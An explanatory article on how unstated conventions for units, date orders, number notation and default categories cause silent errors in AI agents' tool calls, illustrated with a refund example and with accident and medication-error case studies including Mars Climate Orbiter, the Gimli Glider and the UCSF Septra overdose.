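# Convention Mismatches in Units, Dates and Formats as a Source of AI Agent Failures

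## What a convention mismatch is and why ordinary checks miss it

The date 03/04/2026 means 4 March 2026 to most readers in the United States and 3 April 2026 to most readers in Britain. The text does not show which is right, so each reader applies a convention, a shared rule for reading a value that the value does not state. Leaving the rule unstated causes no problem while writer and reader follow the same one. A convention mismatch occurs when they follow different ones. In this example, the reader gets a valid date that is thirty days away from the one the writer meant.

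Convention mismatches turn up in engineering, medicine, trade and travel, wherever values pass between people or programs. They matter for AI agents because much of an agent's work is passing values along. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as looking up an order, booking a room or refunding a payment. Refund tools are now an ordinary product feature. PayPal's toolkit for agents, for example, has included one since June 2025 (Tavakoli, 2025).

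Database researchers described the underlying problem decades ago. Madnick (1995), in *From VLDB to VMLDB (Very MANY Large Data Bases)*, gave two reasons why people leave conventions unstated. One is efficiency, as when an American student tells another "3.8" without adding that the grade scale runs to 4. The other is that a convention can be so familiar inside one office that hardly anyone there knows of an alternative. This causes trouble when the value reaches someone who doesn't know the convention. For example, a program might query another firm's database for a price and get back 23, which could be in dollars or pounds, in single units or thousands, for one item or a block of shares, with or without tax.

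Many of these unstated rules concern units. A unit is a standard amount used to measure a quantity, such as a milligram, a second or a US dollar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit, so a field that holds only 4200 is missing part of the value. A unit's dimension is the kind of quantity it measures, such as mass, time, or a compound like money per coin. Milligrams and kilograms have the same dimension, so a fixed factor converts one into the other. Converting between milligrams and milligrams per kilogram of body weight requires the patient's weight, because the two units have different dimensions.

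A format is the way a person or program writes or stores a value, such as 03/04/2026, 1.500,00 or an old spreadsheet file type. Formats tend to vary by place, and a locale is the set of language and regional conventions that a person, document or program assumes. Software usually refers to a locale by a short code such as en-US. According to *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (Davis, 2026), the data behind such a code traditionally covers dates, times, numbers, currencies, measurement units and sort order, though users can override individual items.

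Knowing one locale may not be enough to interpret a date. W3C's *Date formats*, a guide from the web's standards body, gives the example of a Japanese speaker who finds the date 03/04/02 on a US English page of a German site. The date means 4 March 2002 in the US order, 3 April 2002 in the German order, and 2 April 2003 in the Japanese order, which puts the year first. Even knowing the country doesn't always settle the order, because Canadians use the US order only some of the time.

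### Where a mismatch arises

The writer may follow a convention that the reader has no reason to expect. The reader may apply their own default even though the source stated its convention, because the statement was in a manual or column heading that nobody sent with the value. Or the file or field that carries the value may lose the convention even when neither person makes a mistake. For example, a British clerk types "3 April 2026" into a form, and the form's export program stores it as 03/04/2026, which can also be read as 4 March. Madnick describes a financial database that displayed every value as money, so 28 February 1986 appeared as $19,860,228. Its daily users had no difficulty with this.

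An agent can write a value, as when it turns a customer's request into a number for a payment program, or read one, as when it takes a due date from a supplier's invoice. Often it passes values between two systems, and then it can cause an error without interpreting anything. If an agent copies 03/04/2026 unchanged from a British invoice into a calendar program that expects the US order, the entry is wrong. The same copy would be correct if the calendar expected the British order, so someone who inspects only the agent's step cannot tell whether the entry is right.

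### Five kinds of mismatch

It helps to sort mismatches by what the two parties disagree about. The cases in the table are invented.

| Kind | What the writer puts down | What the writer means | What the reader understands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | A price of 1999 | 1,999 cents, or $19.99 | $1,999 |
| Dimension | A dose of 5 for a child of 20 kg | 5 mg in all | 5 mg per kilogram, so 100 mg |
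| Order | A hotel booking for 07/08/2026 | 7 August | 8 July |
| Notation | An order for 1.500 screws | Fifteen hundred | One and a half |
| Default category | "Mr" before a British surgeon's name | A doctor, since British surgeons customarily drop "Dr" | Someone who is not a doctor and may not prescribe |

Mismatches can occur in scale as well as in units. A discount of 15 percent may appear as 15 or as 0.15. Madnick notes that M after a sum of money stands for millions in some places and thousands in others. NIST advises against the word "billion" because in many countries it means a million million.

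The notation case exists because people follow only half of an international rule. NIST's *SP 330* allows either a point or a comma as the decimal marker, depending on what is customary in the language, but reserves spaces for separating groups of three digits. In practice, Germans group digits with points and Americans with commas, so they write the same number as 1.500 and 1,500, and each form looks like one and a half to readers used to the other. Only numbers with a single mark followed by exactly three digits are ambiguous, so someone who knows both systems would not misread 1.50 or 1.500,00.

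Mismatches in default categories involve no arithmetic. The reader interprets a title, code or label by the meaning it usually has in their own setting, and so files a valid entry under the wrong category.

A single value can have two kinds of mismatch at once, and correcting the first may hide the second. Madnick compared the entries for the car maker Honda in two commercial databases, where one gave the return on equity as 0.11 and the other as 19.57. Each number was correct by its own database's conventions. Part of the gap arose because the first was a fraction and the second a percentage. When both are expressed as percentages, they still differ, at about 11 percent and nearly 20 percent, because the two database providers defined "return" and "equity" differently.

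### A refund call that passes its checks

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program consisting of a function name and argument values. A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts and their types. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting language models to other software, each tool has a name, a prose description and an input schema. The schema is written in JSON Schema, a language for specifying what structured data must look like.

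*Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a shop that owes a customer $42. The agent sends refund(amount: 4200). The customer gets $42 if the payment program counts in cents, but $4,200 if it counts in dollars.

Payment companies use both conventions. Stripe takes a positive integer in the currency's smallest unit, so 4200 in US dollars is $42.00. PayPal takes a text value and a currency code, so "1.00" in US dollars is one dollar. PayPal's published pattern for these values also allows whole numbers, so "4200" matches it and would mean $4,200. But a merchant who sends a PayPal refund through Verifone, another payments company, has to use the smallest unit, so 112 means 1.12. Knowing that a payment involves PayPal is therefore not enough to determine the convention. Multiplying by 100 doesn't always work for Stripe either, because the smallest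 unit of Japanese money is the yen itself. As tianpan.co points out, an agent that always multiplies by 100 would overcharge Japanese customers a hundredfold.

Now suppose that the tool's maker wants to allow refunds of up to $5,000. The call goes through the following checks.

1. The program parses the call. Some systems restrict a model's output so that this step always succeeds, but as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, such a restriction guarantees only that the output parses. The call can still be wrong.
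2. The validator, the program that compares the call with the schema, looks for missing or unknown arguments. The schema requires "amount", and "amount" is there.
3. It checks the type. 4200 is an integer, whether of cents or of dollars.
4. It checks the range. In a tool that counts cents the ceiling of $5,000 appears as 500000, and in a tool that counts dollars it appears as 5000. 4200 is below both.

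*Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for improving agents' tool calls, applies roughly the standard set of rule-based checks, which cover required fields, types, numeric bounds, permitted values, and the length and pattern of text. None of these checks concerns the unit.

A stricter range catches only some of these errors. An agent that sends cents to a dollar tool sends a hundred times the right number, so a ceiling of 5000 stops the call only if the correct refund was above $50. To stop a $42 refund sent as 4200, the maker would need a ceiling below $4,200, which would also block genuine refunds of that size. The reverse error is even harder to catch with a range. If an agent sends 42 to a cents tool, the tool refunds 42 cents, and any minimum low enough to permit small refunds lets it through. Requiring an integer does little, because JSON Schema's *Numeric types* treats 1.0 as an integer,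 so 42.00 also passes. Only an amount that isn't a whole number of dollars, such as 42.50, would fail.

A better check compares the refund with the original payment. Stripe, for example, refuses to refund more than the unrefunded part of a charge. In a tool that takes amounts in dollars, the same rule would block a $4,200 refund on a $42 purchase, but not on a $5,000 order from which the customer had returned one $42 item.

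A schema also cannot make that comparison. *JSON Schema*, a May 2026 working draft (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), requires validation to depend only on the schema and the input. A validator that follows this rule cannot look up the charge, the customer's request or the country the request came from.

The schema can at least mention the unit. The Model Context Protocol's page has an example weather tool whose temperature field has the type "number" and the description "Temperature in celsius". In the draft's terms, this description is an annotation, which documents what a field means but is not used to accept or reject values. If the weather service returned 72 in Fahrenheit, the result would pass. A language model can read the description, or a field name such as amount_cents, and act on it, but validation does not ensure that it will.

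The $4,200 refund is a silent error, a wrong value that passes every automatic check and raises no error message. *Tools Fail* (2024) used "silent" this way for tools that return wrong results with no explicit sign of failure. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, likewise distinguishes loud failures, such as a timeout, from quiet ones, in which the call succeeds but returns a well-formed, wrong value. Both works deal with tools that malfunction, but a convention mismatch can occur without a malfunction. The payment program did what its documentation describes, with a number that was correct by the agent's convention.

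### What trace the error leaves

Scale errors are easier to find after the fact because a given mismatch always changes the value by the same factor. If the writer counts in unit u and the reader in unit v, the writer means n × u and the reader understands n × v, so the ratio is v/u for any n. A reader who takes cents for dollars is always off by a factor of 100, and one who takes milligrams for grams by 1,000. If the writer gives a force in pounds-force and the reader assumes newtons, the force comes out too small by a factor of about 4.45. Notation errors often behave the same way. For example, a reader who mistakes the decimal point in 1.500 for a thousands separator, or the reverse, is off by a factor of 1,000.

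tianpan.co calls such a factor a detectable signature. An unusual factor is the better clue. A slipped decimal point can also produce an error of exactly 100, while few things other than confusing these two units of force produce 4.45.

A reader can see the factor by which a value is off only by comparing the value with something else. For example, a reader who sees 4200 next to a request for $42 will notice the factor of 100 at once. Small factors are easy to miss even then, because the wrong value can still fall within the normal range of the quantity. A body weight of 70 is ordinary for an adult in kilograms and for a child in pounds, although the two weights differ by a factor of 2.2.

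Some errors that look like scale errors have no constant factor. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points, so 10 °C is 50 °F, five times the number, while 100 °C is 212 °F, little more than twice the number. When a reader mistakes a total dose for a dose per kilogram, the factor is the patient's weight in kilograms, so it may be 20 for one patient and 70 for the next. When the error is in a default category, no factor can be calculated because the values aren't numbers.

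Swapping day and month doesn't change dates by a fixed factor or shift either. It moves 03/04/2026 by 30 days, 02/03/2026 by 27 and 01/12/2026 by 323. Sometimes the order is clear from the date itself. Madnick observes that an American can recognise 28-02-86 as day-first because there is no month 28, whereas 01/02/03 could be 2 January 2003, 1 February 2003 or 3 February 2001.

When the day and month are both 12 or less, an agent cannot tell from the date alone whether they have been swapped. A year has 144 such dates. Twelve of them (01/01, 02/02 and so on to 12/12) are the same in either order. The other 132, or 36 percent of an ordinary year, are valid in both orders but refer to different days. The Model Context Protocol's sample error message for an invalid departure date gives the current date as 08/08/2025, which is the same in either order, so an agent that received it could not tell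 from that date which order the server uses.

The order of day and month is easier to determine from a column of dates than from a single date, if the whole column follows one convention. A 25 in the second position of any row shows that the month comes first. If five dates fall at random through the year, the chance that none has a day above 12 is about 1 percent. When a tool call carries only one date, the agent has no other rows to check.

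## Accident investigations in spaceflight and aviation

Accident investigators can sometimes trace a number in a convention mismatch from the program or person that wrote it to the one that misread it. They have done so for a Mars probe that NASA, the US space agency, lost in 1999, a Canadian airliner that ran out of fuel in 1983, and a British holiday flight that took off in 2020 more than a tonne heavier than its paperwork showed. The probe and the airliner suffered scale errors, while the holiday flight's error came from the default category assigned to passengers with the title "Miss".

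### Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals for a lander that would arrive later. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated the spacecraft, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built it, operated it from Denver. Controllers lost contact on 23 September 1999, four minutes after the main engine began firing to put it into orbit around Mars.

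NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to the records of small thruster firings. The spacecraft used flywheels to hold its orientation. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array gradually added momentum to the wheels, and the thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing nudged the spacecraft off course, so the navigators needed to know the size of every nudge. They received this figure in three steps.

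1. After a firing, the spacecraft sent data about it to Earth.
2. A ground program called SM_FORCES, for "small forces", calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file.
3. The navigators' software read the file and updated its estimate of the probe's path.

The Software Interface Specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but the SM_FORCES software wrote it in pound-force seconds. As a result, the navigation software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45 when it calculated the path.

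The ground software gave impulse in English units, while the navigators used metric units. This mismatch occurred even though the specification called for metric units. The board found that the software's developers needed more training in why they had to follow the specification, and it found no evidence that anyone had tested the software against it from end to end. The equivalent software on board the spacecraft used metric units and was correct.

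The error from each thruster firing was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors built up over the nine-month journey. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel out the effects of sunlight, but they later dropped the flip without telling the navigators.

For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because they had format errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. Instead, the contractor emailed the navigators when a firing took place, and they estimated its effect themselves. The format errors were obvious, so people fixed them. By April 1999 the files loaded properly but still used the wrong unit, and the board concluded that the delay had made the unit error harder to catch.

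Within a week of starting to use the files, the navigators could see that the figures understated the effect of the thruster firings. They had trouble measuring by how much because the thrusters pushed the probe mostly sideways, and the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which they used to track its speed, shows only motion towards or away from Earth. The spacecraft also calculated its own velocity changes and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. According to NASA, comparing the spacecraft's calculations with the tracking data early on might have exposed the unit error.

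Further evidence came from the navigators' three methods of estimating the path. The method that used Doppler data alone consistently put the probe closer to Mars than the other two did, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The team discussed its concerns by email but did not file them in the laboratory's formal system for reporting anomalies. It was also understaffed, with only a team leader and one navigator handling the probe while their group ran three Mars missions at once. They had joined shortly before launch, too late to help test the ground software.

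On 15 September the probe made its last planned course correction, which was meant to bring it within 226 km of the Martian surface at its first closest approach. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km. About an hour before the engine fired, the estimate was as low as 110 km. The project team thought the probe could survive down to 80 km. When the navigators later reran the calculation with the thruster figures corrected, they got 57 km.

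A fifth correction could still have raised the probe's path late in the flight, and someone asked for one verbally. The team had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the commands already on board left no time to upload and check a new manoeuvre. A change of orbit might also have made the probe late for its relay duty. Raising the path was the only remaining safeguard that did not require a diagnosis, because it would have given the probe more room whether the cause was a wrong unit or something else.

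The navigators found the cause within days of losing the probe. They consulted the spacecraft engineers on 27 September and had identified the factor of 4.45 by 29 September.

### The fuel calculation for Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa ran out of fuel in mid-air and lost power in both engines. The captain, who also flew gliders, landed it on a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely. The aircraft became known as the Gimli Glider. A Manitoba judge led the public inquiry, and its *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) reconstructed the fuel calculation from handwritten notes and testimony.

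Canadian suppliers sold aviation fuel by the litre, but airlines plan flights by fuel weight. Air Canada's other aircraft used pounds, while the 767, which was new to the fleet with four delivered, used kilograms. The 767's gauges and computers normally handled the conversion, but in Montreal the fuel gauges were blank. The crew and the ground technicians had to measure the depth of fuel in the wing tanks with calibrated sticks, look up the volume in a table, and convert it to weight by hand.

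They asked the fueller for the "specific gravity" and got 1.77, the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. That was the right number for every other Air Canada aircraft type, but they needed the weight in kilograms, about 0.8.

| Step | As worked in Montreal | Worked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel already in the tanks | 3,924 + 3,758 = 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, taken for kilograms but really pounds | 13,597 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
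| Minimum fuel for the trip | 22,300 kg | 22,300 kg |
| Weight still to add | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Volume still to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 litres, rounded to 5,000 | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 = 20,036 litres |

Adding 5,000 litres brought the fuel in the tanks to 12,682 litres. Multiplying this by 1.77 gave about 22,450, which looked like slightly more than the 22,300 kg required. But the result was in pounds, equal to about 10,200 kg, less than half of what the flight needed.

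The fuel on board fell short by the expected factor of 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram. The order for 5,000 litres was too small by a factor of about four, because the mistake had also inflated the calculated weight of the fuel already in the tanks. A constant factor can disappear in this way when a program or a person subtracts one quantity from another, so checking the order alone would not have revealed the factor of 2.2.

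The label "specific gravity" was a better clue, because the term compares a liquid's density with that of water, and a value of 1.77 would mean that jet fuel sinks in water. Air Canada's flight manual gave the fuel's specific gravity as 0.80. But the industry had misused the term for years, and Lockwood found no witness who knew how the misuse had started. The first officer believed that multiplying litres by 1.77 gave kilograms. One technician had an idea that he should roughly halve the result, but he ran out of paper and left the calculations to others.

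Several safeguards should have kept the aircraft on the ground or caught the error.

- **The gauges** were blank because a technician, curious about a known fault, had reset a circuit breaker that a colleague in Edmonton had pulled to keep them working.
- **The minimum equipment list**, which sets out what may be broken on a departing aircraft, forbade take-off without working fuel gauges. The captain knew this, but he believed that the aircraft had already been flying that way and that the maintenance centre could override the list.
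- **A second look at the sums** took place in the cockpit. The captain went over the figures with his own calculator and pronounced them mathematically correct, which they were.
- **A repeat measurement in Ottawa** found 11,430 litres. The captain asked for the specific gravity again, got 1.78 from the fueller there, and arrived at a little over 20,000, about what he expected after the short first leg. A technician who watched him described the result as "units of fuel".

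The last two checks covered the arithmetic but not the unit. The second measurement looked independent because different staff took it in another city, but both measurements used a conversion factor from the same convention, so the second answer was bound to agree with the first.

Nobody was clearly responsible for converting the fuel quantity. Older aircraft of this size carried a third crew member who managed fuel. When the 767 arrived without one, the pilots' managers assumed that maintenance would do the conversion, while maintenance assumed that the pilots would. Neither group had any training in it. Yet that morning in Edmonton, a fueller and the incoming captain had each done the conversion correctly for the same aircraft. The captain knew from experience that the factor was about 0.8, and he and his first officer had about a minute and a half for the check.

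Lockwood calls the "metric mix-up" explanation "simplistic and inaccurate", and argues that people confused metric volume with metric weight. He overstates his case, since his own worked example shows people mistaking pounds for kilograms. He shows more convincingly that many other things had to go wrong before the mix-up could lead to empty tanks.

Lockwood's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety* (1985), the fifth part of the inquiry's report, covers the remedies. By then Air Canada had printed charts that converted centimetres directly to kilograms, replaced the words "specific gravity" on its fuel slips, and told pilots and technicians to calculate the weight separately and compare results. It refused to put the whole fleet on one unit. An internal committee pointed out that the measuring sticks already used centimetres, inches or gallons depending on the aircraft, so staff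 would need careful procedures in any case. Lockwood wanted a single standard and thought the choice between metric and imperial mattered less. Apart from Air Canada and one other Canadian carrier, all the airlines his inquiry examined had standardised.

### Adults checked in as children

On 21 July 2020 a Boeing 737 of the holiday airline TUI left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) classed the flight as a serious incident. According to the AAIB's *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), the airline had upgraded its reservation system while Covid-19 grounded its aircraft. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" an adult woman, but many adult women in Britain use "Miss".

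Airlines estimate passenger weights from standard figures, in this case 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child. The system gave 38 women the weight of a child. The AAIB puts the total discrepancy at 1,244 kg, but 38 times the 34 kg difference is 1,292 kg, and the AAIB does not explain the gap. The load sheet, which pilots use to calculate take-off settings, showed 64,889 kg, so the aircraft was about 2 percent heavier than its crew believed.

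The weight error had little effect on take-off. At the true weight, with the other assumptions unchanged, each take-off speed should have been one knot higher, and the engine fan speed should have been 88.9 percent instead of the 88.3 percent the crew set. But the crew had allowed for a 5-knot tailwind, and the air was calm. Investigators recalculated for calm air and found that the aircraft needed only 88.2 percent at its true weight, so the tailwind allowance happened to make up for the thrust shortfall.

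The upgrade had gone through acceptance testing, but none of the test scenarios covered titles. The airline's staff had discussed passenger titles at training meetings in London that February, but not the link between title and weight. Nothing looked odd for an individual passenger, because "Miss" was a valid title and 35 kg a valid weight.

The mistake was easier to see in the totals. The load sheet listed 65 children, while the flight plan, prepared earlier, had predicted 29 and a take-off weight 1,606 kg higher. The pilots noticed both differences. The commander thought 65 was high but plausible, because he remembered passengers cancelling and changing trips at short notice before the airline stopped flying. The pilots also checked the baggage and taxi fuel figures, found them acceptable, and departed. A company rule required a new load sheet after any last-minute change above 500 kg,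 but it could help only if someone recognised the discrepancy as an error.

By then the airline had known of the fault for eleven days. On 10 July a flight dispatcher had spotted an adult listed as a child, and a search of the same flight found two more. No one filed a safety report. Staff began changing "Miss" to "Ms" by hand each day, and on 17 July the programmers added software that did the same. The software could change a booking only before check-in, which opened online 24 hours before departure. The teams making the manual corrections did not work over the weekend. Passengers for the Tuesday morning flight could therefore check in early on Monday, before anyone had corrected their titles, and a programmer was also altering the new software that day. Three TUI aircraft left the UK with wrong load sheets on 21 July.

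### The one-line story and the board's findings

In the popular account, Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because one team used English units and the other used metric. JPL announced the mismatch a week after the probe disappeared, in *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. CNN's *NASA's metric confusion caused Mars Orbiter loss* (1999) opened with the same explanation and the orbiter's $125 million cost. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

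In those news stories, NASA officials were already blaming the checks that should have caught the error. Edward Weiler, who ran the agency's space science, told CNN that "the problem here was not the error," and his colleague Carl Pilcher said much the same to the Los Angeles Times.

The mishap board named the failure to use metric units as the single root cause, meaning the first action in the chain that policy or practice could have controlled. It also listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication, thin staffing and a fifth course correction that was never performed. The short version of the story is consistent with the board's root cause but leaves out the specification. It suggests that two teams had different habits, when in fact the project had chosen a unit and one side's software did not comply.

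The board's second report, NASA (2000), looked beyond the unit error to how the project was managed. It described a project that had accepted large cuts in funding and staff under the "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy without tightening its procedures to compensate. To save money, managers kept the laboratory's own technical divisions largely out of the spacecraft's design. The project never marked the thruster software as mission-critical, so the software did not get the level of review that this label would have brought. When interviewers asked who the mission manager was, the answers were hesitant. The board also called the development team's inexperience a key factor in the unit error.

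These findings explain why an ordinary mistake went uncorrected for nine months. They don't explain as well why this probe failed and others did not, since many projects are short of staff and NASA itself grants that all spacecraft projects make mistakes. The loss required both the wrong unit and the failure to catch it. The same overstretched team might well have put the probe into orbit if the file had used newton-seconds, and one good comparison of the file with the spacecraft's own data might have let them fix the unit in an afternoon.

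Sources also disagree about why the navigators' concerns were not acted on. The board found that the navigators had not communicated them effectively. The Space Review, an online magazine, blames managers for refusing to respond until the navigators could prove that the probe was off course. The record partly supports both accounts. The navigators did not use the formal reporting system, but somebody did ask for the fifth correction and did not get it. In both accounts, the people with the evidence could not say what was causing the discrepancy, and the mission carried on as planned while they looked for the cause.

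### Mechanisms without rates

Investigators can question witnesses, recover working papers and rerun a calculation with one value changed, so they can establish how the mismatches affected altitude, fuel and take-off speeds. They also find out when someone could have stopped the error. In these cases, the evidence was usually outside the field that held the wrong value, in a second estimate of the path, a density in a manual or an improbable number of children. People who saw such evidence tended to find an innocent explanation and continue, as clinicians have done when they overrode a dosing alert.

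Parts of these reconstructions are uncertain. Lockwood had to infer some of the Montreal arithmetic because witnesses disagreed and one technician had lost his sheet of sums. Nobody recovered the Mars probe. The board said it might have passed through the atmosphere and gone back into orbit around the Sun, while NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a later safety case study, presumes that heat and drag destroyed it. Claims that an earlier comparison or a better test would have caught the error are judgements made in hindsight.

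Accident reports cannot show how common such errors are, because an investigation normally begins only after something has visibly gone wrong. If the three women on the flight of 10 July had been the only passengers affected, the load sheet would have been wrong by about 100 kg and probably no investigator would have heard of it. The AAIB gives the number of flights with wrong load sheets on 21 July, but not how many flights the upgraded system handled or how many errors staff corrected in time. Lockwood examined a success as well as the failures. On his evidence, staff at three airports converted the 767's fuel that day, and those at two of them got it wrong. This does not show how often airline staff make the mistake, since he studied that day only because the aircraft had run out of fuel.

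## Case reports from medication dosing

A hospital that treats teenagers works with two conventions at once, as Air Canada did in 1983. Doctors usually write adult doses as a total, such as 160 mg, and many children's doses as an amount per kilogram of body weight. In 2013 a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) typed a total dose into a field that took amounts per kilogram, and a 16-year-old boy swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one.

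Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, interviewed the people involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around the case. Most published accounts derive from his reporting, so their agreement on the main facts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### The order for one tablet

The boy had a rare genetic disorder that causes repeated infections and had come in for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic. Salber (2015) reports in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* that a pharmacist told the resident, a doctor in training, to change her first entry so that the dose would be 160 mg. She typed 160, but the unit on the screen was milligrams per kilogram. Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, calls this "just a simple glitch".

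The software then worked out how many tablets to dispense. The accounts don't give the boy's weight, but the result implies about 38.5 kg.

1. It multiplied the entry by his weight: 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg.
2. It divided by the tablet strength. A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient that doctors use to state the dose, according to *Septra PI*, the drug's prescribing information. So 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg = 38.5 tablets.

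The intended dose was one tablet, but it was multiplied by the boy's weight in kilograms, so he got one tablet for every kilogram he weighed.

The pharmacist's request may have come from the dosing rules. UCSF's *Pediatric Antimicrobial Dosing at Benioff Children's Hospitals* recommends 5 mg of trimethoprim per kilogram for a mild to moderate infection, up to a maximum of 160 mg. For this boy, 5 mg/kg would have been about 193 mg, which is over the maximum and isn't a whole number of tablets.

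Sources give different explanations for why the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, and they could both be true. Salber reports that the software kept whichever unit the doctor had last used. EyeWorld (2017), an eye surgeons' magazine, reports that milligrams per kilogram was the default for patients under 40 kg, though it also says the pharmacist wrote the order, which conflicts with the other accounts. If EyeWorld is right about the threshold, the same keystrokes for a boy two kilograms heavier would have ordered one tablet.

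### What each check compared

The order went through several people and machines before it reached the boy.

| Step | What it compared | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert to the doctor | The dose with the usual range | It warned of an overdose, and she dismissed it |
| Alert to the pharmacist | The dose with the usual range | It warned of an overdose, and the pharmacist dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's review | The new order with the requested change | The number 160 was there |
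| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | It supplied 38½ tablets in sealed, barcoded packets |
| Nurse | The tablets with her own experience | She thought the dose looked large |
| Barcode scan | The packet with the order | It confirmed the dose |

Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw what they expected to see, because the pharmacy had asked for 160 and the order came back with 160. Wachter also pointed out that a handwritten order would have given only the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. With an order for "one tablet", nobody could have accidentally multiplied the dose by the boy's weight.

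In *The downsides of automating health care*, the surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) thinks that a pharmacist counting out the tablets by hand twenty years earlier would probably have questioned them. That is plausible, because a pile of 38½ tablets is conspicuous. But the older process also caused errors, including through bad handwriting and copying mistakes. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records and barcoding.

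The nurse noticed the pile of tablets, but she was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. According to EyeWorld, she had only ever given this drug as a liquid or through a drip, so she had little idea how many tablets were normal. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the first packet instead. The screen showed 39 tablets, which was the order rounded up. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets, which filled half a cup.

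She wanted to know whether 39 tablets was a sensible dose, but the scanner could only check whether the packet matched the order, which it did. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), the boy later felt numb and tingling all over and became anxious and mildly confused. He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

### Why two people dismissed a correct alert

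The overdose alerts were the only automatic check on whether the dose made sense, and they worked. Wachter attributes the response to them to the number of alerts staff received. He says that in one month UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists 160,000, a combined total of more than 6,000 a day. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. Another AHRQ PSNet commentary reports that physicians override computerised alerts up to 95 percent of the time.

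Colleagues had also told the resident to "just ignore the alerts", according to the primer *Alert Fatigue*. That was reasonable advice for most alerts, but Seegert reports that the software did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Dismissing alerts for doses slightly over the limit therefore made doctors more used to dismissing an alert like the one for a dose 38 times too large.

Asking people to justify an override doesn't necessarily make them think. One doctor told EyeWorld that he always types "Benefit outweighs risk" when a certain message requires a reason before an order can proceed.

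Wachter wants hospitals to review their alerts one by one and remove those that people always dismiss. He argues that an unnecessary alert is dangerous because it makes people less likely to notice the next one. But people may also dismiss useful alerts out of habit. If doctors click through every overdose warning, a hospital that looked only at dismissals might delete the warning that was right in this case. In a study summarised on AHRQ PSNet, investigators used a better test. They reviewed antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts and found that these were associated with dosing errors, and that many overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the results to refine the alerts and drop some of the useless ones.

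### Zinc in milligrams

Babies born too early to feed normally may receive parenteral nutrition, a nutrient solution given through a vein. Hospital pharmacies often mix it individually for each patient. In November 2006, a premature girl died at Summerlin Hospital Medical Center in Las Vegas after the pharmacy prepared a bag with 1,000 times the zinc her doctor had ordered.

The order was for 330 micrograms (mcg) of zinc per 100 ml of solution. The pharmacist had to convert this to an amount per kilogram of body weight before entering it. For a baby weighing w kilograms who receives V millilitres, the dose is 3.3 × V ÷ w micrograms per kilogram. She converted it correctly but then selected milligrams as the unit, which made the dose 1,000 times too large, whatever the baby's weight or the size of the bag. As with the captain's calculator in Montreal, checking the arithmetic would not have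 revealed the error.

Drug Topics' *Infant death leads to changes at Las Vegas hospital* (2007) reports her testimony to the Nevada State Board of Pharmacy. She admitted choosing the wrong unit, but told the board that the newborn intensive care unit wrote its orders by volume of solution, not by the patient's weight. A lawyer for the parents criticised the hospital for not requiring all its doctors to write these orders the same way. A common convention would have removed the need for a conversion, though someone would still have had to enter the unit.

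Neither the pharmacy computer nor the compounding machine, which measures the ingredients into the bag, flagged the dose. Milligrams are a valid unit, and such systems can reject an excessive amount only if someone has entered a maximum for that ingredient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, later urged hospitals to set and test these maximums for parenteral nutrition. It also asked drug database suppliers to create warnings for intravenous zinc where none existed.

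Human checks failed too, as two more pharmacists missed the error and several nurses handled the order or the bag without stopping it. A nurse can't see how much zinc is dissolved in a bag the way she can see that a cup contains too many tablets. The board fined each of the three pharmacists $2,500 and the hospital $10,000, the most it could impose. The hospital hired a pharmacist who specialised in children and changed its policy on nutrition orders.

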